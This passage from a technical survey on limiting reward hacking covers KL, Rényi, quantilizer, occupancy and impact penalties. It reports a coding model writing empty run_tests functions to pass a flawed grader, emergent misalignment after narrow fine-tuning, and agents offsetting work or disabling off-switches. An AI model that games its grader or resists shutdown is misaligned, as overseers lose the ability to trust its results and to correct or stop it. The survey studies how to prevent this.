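With the light tail, the exploit requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats wherever the policy sets the threshold. With the heavy tail, the policy can make the required divergence arbitrarily small, so no beta is large enough to rule out the exploit. The formula for q is also undefined in this case, because Z is infinite.

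With a light tail, a small divergence allows only a small change in average reward. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, but it isn't enough for the noise in the proxy to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose that quality follows a standard normal distribution, and that the proxy is exactly right for very good and very bad responses but has zero-mean noise for middling ones. If the noise is large enough, selecting for an extremely high proxy score picks out middling responses whose noise happened to be large and positive, and average quality falls back to its level before selection.

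#### What the tails of real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts, but the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

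Random sampling seldom reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences with the highest possible Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, but Llama would almost never produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and gain only about 0.02 units of reward, which is very little for so much divergence. This is encouraging, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards are evidence, not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too.

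Even when a reward model's errors are light-tailed, a KL penalty may not keep true quality from falling. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under optimisation, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors weren't independent, because features that wrongly raise a reward model's score may also make a response worse. They also note that they showed only that their exploit exists, and that ordinary training may never find it.

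#### Bounding the reward or changing the divergence

Bounding the reward removes its heavy tail and is probably the simplest fix for a chatbot, but it is riskier when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. Clipping a trading agent's rewards, for example, can give a large loss and a ruinous one the same penalty.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the penalty to a Rényi divergence. This divergence raises the ratio of the two policies' probabilities to a power before averaging, so it penalizes a huge increase in a rare output's probability much more than KL does. In the heavy-tailed example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 nats at the lower threshold and 16.1 at the higher one, so the penalty now grows as the exploit becomes more extreme.

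A fixed Rényi budget provably limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, including some for which a KL budget sets no limit. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences that fool the reward model, the Rényi penalty kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than the KL penalty did. Since ordinary reward models appear light-tailed, the Rényi penalty is mainly a precaution in case one turns out to be heavy-tailed.

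### A coding grader that accepts fake tests

A policy can exploit an outright flaw in an automatic grader as well as the subtle mistakes of a reward model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. Their grader had a known flaw. It ran a function called run_tests, which the model could write, and passed the solution if the function raised no error. An empty test therefore earned as much as a correct program. They counted a response as a hack if it defined a run_tests function that passed but its solution was wrong.

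Every training problem came with a system prompt that cast the model as a programmer. The evaluation then used this prompt and three others: the default with no system message, a "helpful assistant" prompt, and one that forbade hacking.

They compared two ways of using the frozen base model as a reference, both with a weight of 0.05. The ordinary KL penalty kept the policy close to the base model on the programming problems themselves. Their alternative, persona-preserving regularisation, had the model generate responses under the default prompt and penalised divergence from the base model only there, leaving the policy free under the programmer prompt. They also tried inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the hack during training in the hope that the model won't hack when it isn't asked to.

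| Training | Accuracy, programmer prompt | Hacking, programmer prompt | Average accuracy, all four prompts | Range of hacking, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.0% | 0.0% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% ± 7.8 | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| GRPO, ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0.0% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% ± 0.4 | 44.2% | 0.0–0.2% |
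| GRPO, inoculation prompting | 39.1% ± 3.7 | 42.7% ± 10.4 | 39.1% | 23.3–45.1% |

Without a penalty, about half the responses were hacks, and the prompt that forbade hacking made no useful difference. Either penalty almost eliminated the hacks.

The accuracy results are less certain. Under the programmer prompt, training without a penalty improved accuracy by 7.4 percentage points over the base model. Training with the ordinary penalty improved it by 2.7 points and training with the default-prompt penalty by 6.2, but the spreads overlap. The default-prompt penalty scored 3 to 5 points higher than the ordinary one under all four prompts, so it probably has a real advantage, although the four comparisons aren't independent because they use the same trained models.

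#### Why the hacks disappeared

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a penalty under one prompt prevents hacking under another because the model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Keeping this persona intact makes the model less likely to try the exploit under any of them, and reinforcement learning can only reward an exploit that the model tries.

Their supervised experiments support the second part of this explanation. In these, the model trained directly on examples of hacking, so it didn't have to discover how to hack. A similar penalty under the default prompt cut Qwen3-4B's hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but hacking under the training prompt was 74.2% with the penalty and 69.0% without it. A penalty under the default prompt is therefore a poor safeguard when the training data demonstrates the bad behaviour.

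The formula for q helps explain the ordinary penalty's result. A hack and a correct program earn the same reward, so their relative odds at the optimum are the same as in the base model. If the base model sometimes solves a problem and almost never cheats, correct programs remain much more likely than hacks. On a problem the base model can't solve, however, the only alternatives to a hack are failures, which earn less. If a pass is worth one unit more than a failure, a beta of 0.05 allows the odds of hacking to rise 485-million-fold. The 0% on hard problems therefore probably means that the model never found the exploit during training, and a longer run or a model that explores more might still find it.

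The same property can make a KL penalty harmful. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes the penalty as committing the model to the base model's mix of honest and hacked answers among those the grader accepts. This helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without a penalty. In an experiment where training was already reducing hacks, raising beta to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Designers should therefore measure how often the base model's accepted answers are hacks before relying on a penalty.

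### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. A model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday question. This worries companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because the customers' data may look fairly harmless.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested a KL penalty as a defence in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security. During training, they penalised divergence from the original model on the fine-tuning texts, with a coefficient of 0.1. They asked the fine-tuned models 24 general questions, and another model judged how many answers were misaligned but coherent. They also tested for harmful answers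 in the domain of the training data.

| Training data | Misaligned on general questions: no penalty | With KL penalty | Misaligned in the training domain: no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment on general questions in every case, and it also made the answers more coherent. It reduced the narrow behaviour less. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice still gave bad medical advice about a third of the time. Good results on general questions therefore don't show that the model is safe in the area where it was trained.

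Each figure comes from a single run, and emergent misalignment is hard to measure reliably. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but much of the apparent recovery came from differences in the length of the training responses. The reductions in the table are large enough that the penalty probably works, but small differences between defences are weak evidence that one works better than another.

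#### Harmless tasks that the penalty blocks

A KL penalty discourages unfamiliar behaviour, whether or not it is harmful. To show this, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a task in which the model had to simplify algebraic expressions whose symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for another operation. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions. With the penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. The penalty did not hurt performance when the symbols kept their normal meanings.

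Most real tasks don't contradict what the model knows so directly. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model's score rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. In a reinforcement learning test on school maths, a smaller model improved from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with one. The danger seems greatest when the new task requires answers to which the reference assigns very low probability. A company that redefines common terms in its own data might have this problem, which pilot runs with and without the penalty would reveal.

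Mixing ordinary instruction data into the training set is a good alternative to the KL penalty for this particular problem. Kaczér and colleagues added an extra 5%, choosing examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did and leaving out refusals. This reduced general misalignment by about 94% on average, and the model still learned OpSwap. Its answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty, but more coherent than with no defence.

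#### What happens when the penalty stops

Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaczér and colleagues summarise, found that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment during training, but a little further training without the penalty brings it back. They attribute this to general misalignment being easier to learn than narrow misalignment, because it needs a smaller change to the model's weights and is a more stable solution. The penalty keeps the model from reaching that solution during training but does not make it harder to reach after the penalty is removed.

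A provider that uses this defence should therefore apply the penalty in every later round of fine-tuning and repeat the general questions after each one, but it can't do either once customers have the weights.

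## Quantilizers and occupancy penalties as alternatives to KL

Under a KL penalty, a high enough proxy reward can still make a rare bad action common. Quantilizers address this by capping how much more often a policy can take any action than the reference does. A KL penalty also compares the probabilities of actions and ignores where those actions lead. Occupancy penalties instead compare the situations that the policy and the reference reach.

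### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Jessica Taylor devised the method at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI system told to cure cancer, which might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of another fatal disease. People almost never do this, so a quantilizer whose reference policy imitates people would rarely do it.

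The fraction q is a share of the reference policy's probability, not of the number of actions. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up 1% of that probability, and chooses among them in proportion to their reference probabilities. At q = 1, it imitates the reference. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring action that the reference ever takes.

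The safety bound has a short proof. Let ρ(a) be the reference's probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer divides the probabilities of the actions it keeps by q so that they sum to one, and gives the rest zero. (An action on the boundary keeps only part of its probability.) So Q(a) is never more than ρ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost, zero or greater, that the proxy reward misses. Then

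expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ ρ(a) × c(a).

If q is 0.01 and the reference's expected cost is 0.00001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001. Designers only need to know that the reference's average cost is low, not which actions are costly.

The earlier bad response has a reference probability of 0.0001. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives it a probability of at most 1%, however highly the proxy scores it. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is at most ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, but a policy constrained only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could give the same response a probability of 57%.

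No rule with the same guarantee against an unknown cost gets more proxy reward than a quantilizer. If a rule takes some action 200 times as often as the reference does, and all the hidden cost falls on that action, the expected cost is 200 times the reference's. To guarantee at most 100 times the reference's expected cost, a rule must therefore take no action more than 100 times as often as the reference does. A quantilizer gets the most proxy reward under that cap by taking the highest-scoring actions as often as the cap allows before moving to lower-scoring ones.

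A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests best-of-n sampling from the reference as a simpler version that is almost as good. Best-of-n chooses any given action at most n times as often as the reference does, because the action must appear among the n draws. Best-of-100 therefore has the same 100-fold limit, but it needs 100 samples per decision. Training a model to quantilize without that much sampling is harder, and a reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls it an open problem.

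### Choosing q

A smaller q gives more proxy reward but weakens the guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that if the reference's expected hidden cost is k, the quantilizer's true performance is at least the average proxy reward of the top fraction q minus k/q.

Suppose the reference's proxy rewards range evenly from 0 to 1. The top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and the guarantee, 1 − q/2 − k/q, is highest when q is √(2k). With k at 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees 0.8. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees only 0.48, and a q of 0.01 guarantees about −1. If the actions all have similar proxy rewards, *When to use quantilization* recommends imitation, because departing from the reference gains almost nothing.

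All this assumes that the proxy misses costs but not large benefits. Suppose 1% of the reference's actions have a hidden cost of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden benefit of 1,000. The reference looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only harmful actions. Carey proves that when hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If the costs have a known limit but the benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation.

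### Why the bound weakens over many steps

The factor of 1/q applies to a single decision. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes three decisions in a row, the factors can multiply to a million. A harmful sequence of three actions, each with a reference probability of 0.01, happens once in a million episodes under the reference, but the quantilizer could carry it out in every episode. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the method's known problems.

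Designers can restore the original bound by treating a whole episode as one action and sampling from the top 1% of episodes. But this spreads the same amount of selection across all the steps, so in a twenty-step episode it is about as selective as choosing from the top 79% at each step.

Quantilizing each step separately is reasonable if the total cost is the sum of the steps' costs and no action changes what the system faces later, because the total is then at most 1/q times the reference's. Many real tasks don't meet these conditions. For example, twenty bank transfers may each look ordinary but together empty an account. A quantilizer is therefore a better choice than a KL penalty mainly for systems that make a few separate decisions, where the worry is a rare and very costly action.

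### What Carey's tests found

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards, using five random seeds. Each quantilizer learned to imitate only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward.

| Game | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What pure optimisation did | Quantilizers against plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing | Somewhat worse |
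| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat pure optimisation in all three games, but they beat imitation only in Hopper. This is disappointing, especially for Video Pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applies. The amount of data may explain it. The top 1% of demonstrations is 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and a network can't learn much from four demonstrations. The exact settings are also unclear, because Carey's methods section gives 0.125 as the smallest q while the results include 0.01.

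The proof of the 1/q bound applies to an ideal quantilizer with full access to the reference policy. A network trained on a few filtered demonstrations only approximates that quantilizer, so the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for it.

### How similar actions lead to different states

A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there. An occupancy penalty compares the learned policy's frequencies with those of the reference policy, unlike an impact penalty, which compares the state of the world with a baseline.

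Suppose a robot works for 1,000 steps in a building where a faulty sensor gives it one point of proxy reward for each step it spends in a certain spot. Once it enters the spot, it can't leave. At each step outside the spot, the reference policy enters it with probability 0.00001 and the learned policy with probability 0.001. On average, the reference policy spends about 5 of the 1,000 steps there, and the learned policy about 368.

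The total KL divergence over the episode is only about 2.3 nats. The two policies differ in how often they enter the spot but behave identically once inside, so the divergence stops growing while reward keeps accumulating. The learned policy gains about 363 points, which outweighs the KL penalty even with beta at 100. An occupancy penalty is instead based on time at the spot, which increases roughly 70-fold.

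Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulator of diabetes patients, where the proxy reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy slightly more likely than the reference to give a little less insulin left patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that no penalty in a broad family based on action probabilities, which includes KL, can guarantee that a policy with a higher penalised reward than the reference also has a higher true reward.

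### Where chi-squared comes from

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy requires its correlation r with the true reward to be positive under the reference policy. If a learned reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε.

Their bound on hacking follows from the correlation in four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference.
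2. Define the error as the rescaled proxy minus r times the rescaled true reward. Under the reference, its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 − r².
3. Let μ be the learned policy's occupancy measure and ν the reference's. The average error under the learned policy is the sum of (μ − ν) × error over all states and actions.
4. Divide (μ − ν) by √ν, multiply the error by √ν, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The average error is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), where χ² is the sum of (μ − ν)²/ν.

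The last quantity is the chi-squared divergence. It enters because the correlation fixes only the variance of the error under the reference, and chi-squared determines how large an average error that variance allows under another policy. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with both gains relative to the reference and in the standard deviations from the first step.

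Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. With a chi-squared divergence of 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8 = 1. With a divergence of 25, the bound is −1.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

The bound suggests penalizing the square root of chi-squared, with a coefficient of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation. This is more guidance than theory gives for beta, but designers can't measure r without some access to the true reward. In some cases, a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, so the penalty may prevent hacking without allowing any improvement.

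Chi-squared also treats rare events more strictly than KL does. If a policy visits a state 100 times as often as the reference does, each visit adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the KL divergence and 99 to chi-squared. (Total variation, which only adds up the shifts in probability, would be worse than either, because it ignores how rare the state was.)

### Results in five environments

Because occupancy measures cannot be computed exactly in a large environment, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the learned policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output estimates the log of the ratio between how often the two policies produce a given state and action, and training converts this estimate into a penalty on the reward. Each training round needs fresh runs of both policies, so engineers must be able to run the reference policy in the environment.

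They compared penalties in traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, a small world where a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model training. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds for every setting except language-model training. Higher is better. The occupancy columns are based on state-action pairs.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
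|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulator, an action penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the reference, while each occupancy penalty achieved most of the possible gain. In traffic, the ordinary KL penalty was nearly as good as the occupancy penalties. In the pandemic simulator, the best result, −10.24 from a KL penalty on states alone, fell far short of training on the true reward.

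Most of the benefit came from comparing occupancy rather than actions, since chi-squared on actions did about as well as KL on actions. But every figure uses the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which designers couldn't identify in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients, so a poorly chosen coefficient should do less damage.

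For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are mathematically the same, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. The only remaining difference is the choice of divergence, and chi-squared scored slightly higher than KL (16.94 against 16.81), while the reference scored 16.37. Occupancy penalties are more useful for agents that act over many steps in an environment where chance plays a part or different actions can lead to the same state.

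### When the best policy is far from the reference

An occupancy penalty works only if hacking moves the policy sufficiently further from the reference than good behaviour does. Suppose the reference earns a proxy reward of 10, the best policy earns 20 at a distance of 5, and a hacking policy earns 50 at a distance of 8. The best policy outscores the reference only if the penalty coefficient is below (20 − 10)/5 = 2, and it outscores the hacking policy only if the coefficient is above (50 − 20)/(8 − 5) = 10, so no coefficient meets both conditions. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 25, any coefficient between 1.5 and 2 would work.

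In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) checked how often such a coefficient exists. In each of four small grid worlds, they trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit and used it as the reference. They also trained a hacking policy on the proxy reward and an "Oracle" policy on the true reward. They then estimated each policy's proxy reward and occupancy measure from 1,000 runs and looked for any coefficient that ranked the Oracle above the other two.

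They repeated this for ten seeds and two divergences, KL and the square root of chi-squared. They also turned the trained value estimates into policies in two ways: softmax, which favours higher-valued actions, and epsilon-greedy, which takes the highest-valued action but acts at random 5% of the time. The table shows how many of the ten seeds had a suitable coefficient.

| Environment | Root chi-squared, softmax | KL, softmax | Root chi-squared, epsilon-greedy | KL, epsilon-greedy |
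|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Absent Supervisor | 10 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Tomato Watering | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A coefficient existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, even though the test allowed a different one for each seed. But Opryshko and colleagues ranked three finished policies and didn't train any with the penalty. Training might have found a fourth policy that improved on the reference without hacking, even if it did worse than the Oracle. In Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato world, which had a different reference, training with the chi-squared occupancy penalty did at least as well as training on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues' result is good evidence that an occupancy penalty can rule out the best policy, but weaker evidence that it rules out all improvement.

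Opryshko and colleagues' own method needs no reference policy. When the agent receives a reward that its reward model didn't predict, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current reward model and value estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score. Across the four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward.

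The method needs initial data free of hacking, and without pretraining on such data it did no better than an ordinary agent. Designers therefore have to trust a dataset instead of a policy. Much of the benefit may come from that dataset, because freezing the reward model after pretraining matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. The checks made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

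A poor reference can still help correct a proxy reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask people to compare runs of the reference with runs of a policy trained on the proxy. They use the answers to learn a correction to the proxy, mainly by lowering its reward for behaviour that people rejected, and then retrain the policy. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and the final policy didn't have to stay near the reference.

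## Choosing the baseline for an impact penalty

An occupancy penalty needs repeated runs of the reference policy. An impact penalty needs only an estimate of one state of the world, the baseline. Lindner and colleagues write the agent's reward at each step in a form that fits most published methods:

reward = specified reward − lambda × d(actual state, baseline state).

The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and lambda sets that number's weight, as beta does for a KL penalty. Designers can choose the baseline, the deviation measure and lambda separately. The baseline needs particular care because a poor one can reward the agent for actions unrelated to its task.

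### Three baselines and the policies behind them

The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. If anything besides the agent changes the world, no policy would keep it in that state, so the implied reference is a static world.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had followed a reference policy of doing nothing at every step since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a stricter version in which the AI system is never turned on. To give that event a probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The two versions differ when the agent's presence alone changes things. For example, people may leave the washing-up for a household robot even if it never moves.

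The stepwise inaction baseline, introduced in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The reference policy copies the agent until that action and then does nothing, so the baseline includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier.

Each baseline also assumes something about why the world suits people. As Turner and colleagues put it, the starting-state baseline assumes that the world was already well arranged when the agent began. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange the world well, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep readjusting to what the agent does.

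### Interference

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a small grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting-state baseline and either of their two more refined deviation measures, the agent took the dish off. The starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent avoided a penalty by preventing the customer from eating it.

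This is interference, where the agent stops changes it didn't cause. Both inaction baselines prevented interference because the customer also eats the sushi under them.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines an incentive to interfere. A penalty creates this incentive if some policy scores better than the baseline policy when the task reward is zero and only the penalty remains. This suggests a practical check, which is to train an agent on the penalty alone and see whether it gains anything by departing from the baseline policy.

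### Offsetting

The inaction baseline has a different problem. Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking it off. Lambda is 0.2, and the deviation is 1 at each step where the vase differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise. Eight steps are left, including the rescue. After the rescue, the agent can keep the vase off the belt, or put it back at the next step and let it break.

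| Baseline | Keep the vase | Put it back |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 1 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.6 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Stepwise inaction, without rollouts | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent never touches the vase, so a rescued vase incurs a penalty of 0.2 at every remaining step. Keeping the vase therefore scores less than ignoring it, which scores 0. The highest-scoring plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back. This is called offsetting, where the agent undoes its own work to get closer to the baseline.

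A smaller lambda doesn't remove the incentive to put the vase back. Keeping the vase scores 1 − 8 × lambda and putting it back scores 1 − lambda, so putting it back is better for any lambda above zero. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive by penalizing each change only once, when the agent makes it. Putting the vase back is a second change and adds another penalty of 0.2.

In Krakovna and colleagues' version of this task, most penalties with the inaction baseline produced offsetting, and none with the stepwise baseline did. The inaction baseline did not produce offsetting when the penalty excluded reversible changes, because taking the vase off the belt then incurred no penalty and the agent had no reason to put it back.

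### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline can miss harm that takes time to appear. Suppose the agent takes a vase from a shelf and puts it on the belt, and the penalty counts only broken vases. Right after the move, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline. By the time it breaks, the baseline starts from a state in which the vase was already on the belt, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent receives no penalty.

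Inaction rollouts fix this. After each action, a model of the environment simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first simulation and stays on its shelf in the second, so the agent is penalized when it puts the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues compare the simulations at every future step, giving later steps less weight. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards.

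Rollouts need an accurate model of the environment, and they can also penalise effects that the agent would prevent. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it does nothing after leaving the ground, so it can't prepare to land, and the penalty includes a fall that would never happen. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction.

### When undoing an action is right

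Some offsetting is useful. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A careful person would close the door, which undoes an earlier action.

The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door, even with rollouts. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulation. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, and it takes an extra step. If the deviation measure penalises every change, closing the door adds a further penalty, because it saves a vase that would break in the baseline. In the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent never opens the door and the vase survives, so closing the door brings the world closer to the baseline.

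For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend running the baseline from the start, whereas their earlier paper on relative reachability favoured the stepwise version. To stop the agent from undoing its task, they propose rewarding it at every step where the task remains done. In the conveyor-belt example, keeping the vase would score 8 × (1 − 0.2) = 6.4, and putting it back would still score 0.8.

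Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh side effects that come with the finished state. Many tasks, such as running a factory, have no finished state. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off, since each further step with the vase gives it a reward of 0.8.

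One proposal is to separate the effects of completing the task, such as the vase surviving, from the effects of steps along the way, such as the door being left open. The agent could then undo only the second kind. But this requires a causal model of the environment and a clear goal state, so it isn't a general solution. Without a general solution, the inaction baseline suits tasks whose finished state is easy to reward, and the stepwise baseline with rollouts suits tasks where the greater danger is that the agent undoes the result.

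### Measuring what remains possible

A deviation measure that only counts differences penalizes moving a chair as much as breaking it. An alternative, unreachability, measures how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But it reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase receives the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box sideways, which leaves the box movable, or take a shorter route that jams it in a corner. Even after the sideways push, the agent can't restore the exact starting state, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both routes therefore received the same unreachability penalty, and the agent jammed the box with all three baselines.

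Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how much harder it has become to reach every other state. If a state takes N steps to reach, its reachability is γ^N, where γ is a discount factor just below 1, and an unreachable state scores 0. The penalty is the average, over all states, of

max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the actual state).

With γ at 0.99, a state that is 10 steps from the baseline but 20 steps from the actual state contributes 0.904 − 0.818, or about 0.09. The same state contributes 0.90 if the agent has made it unreachable. Jamming the box in a corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing the box sideways.

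#### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals the agent might have. For each auxiliary reward, Turner and colleagues calculate the most total reward the agent could still earn after its proposed action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these two values, divided by the sum of the values for doing nothing.

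The auxiliary rewards can be random. Breaking equipment makes many different goals harder for an agent to achieve, so it probably also makes it harder to achieve the goal that designers should have specified. In one grid world, five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effect.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, mainly to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that disables its off-switch can achieve more than one that gets switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it. The disadvantage is that AUP also penalises improvements to the world.

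Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid jamming a crate, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. "Yes" in the table means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
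| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline without rollouts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, stepwise baseline, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

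The inaction baseline caused offsetting with the vase, and the starting-state baseline caused interference with the pallet. The off-switch result shows how much rollouts can matter. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent is on. If the agent still has one more chance to disable the switch, disabling it now instead of at the next step changes its attainable reward by only 1, before scaling. A rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing ends in shutdown, so the difference becomes 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.996.

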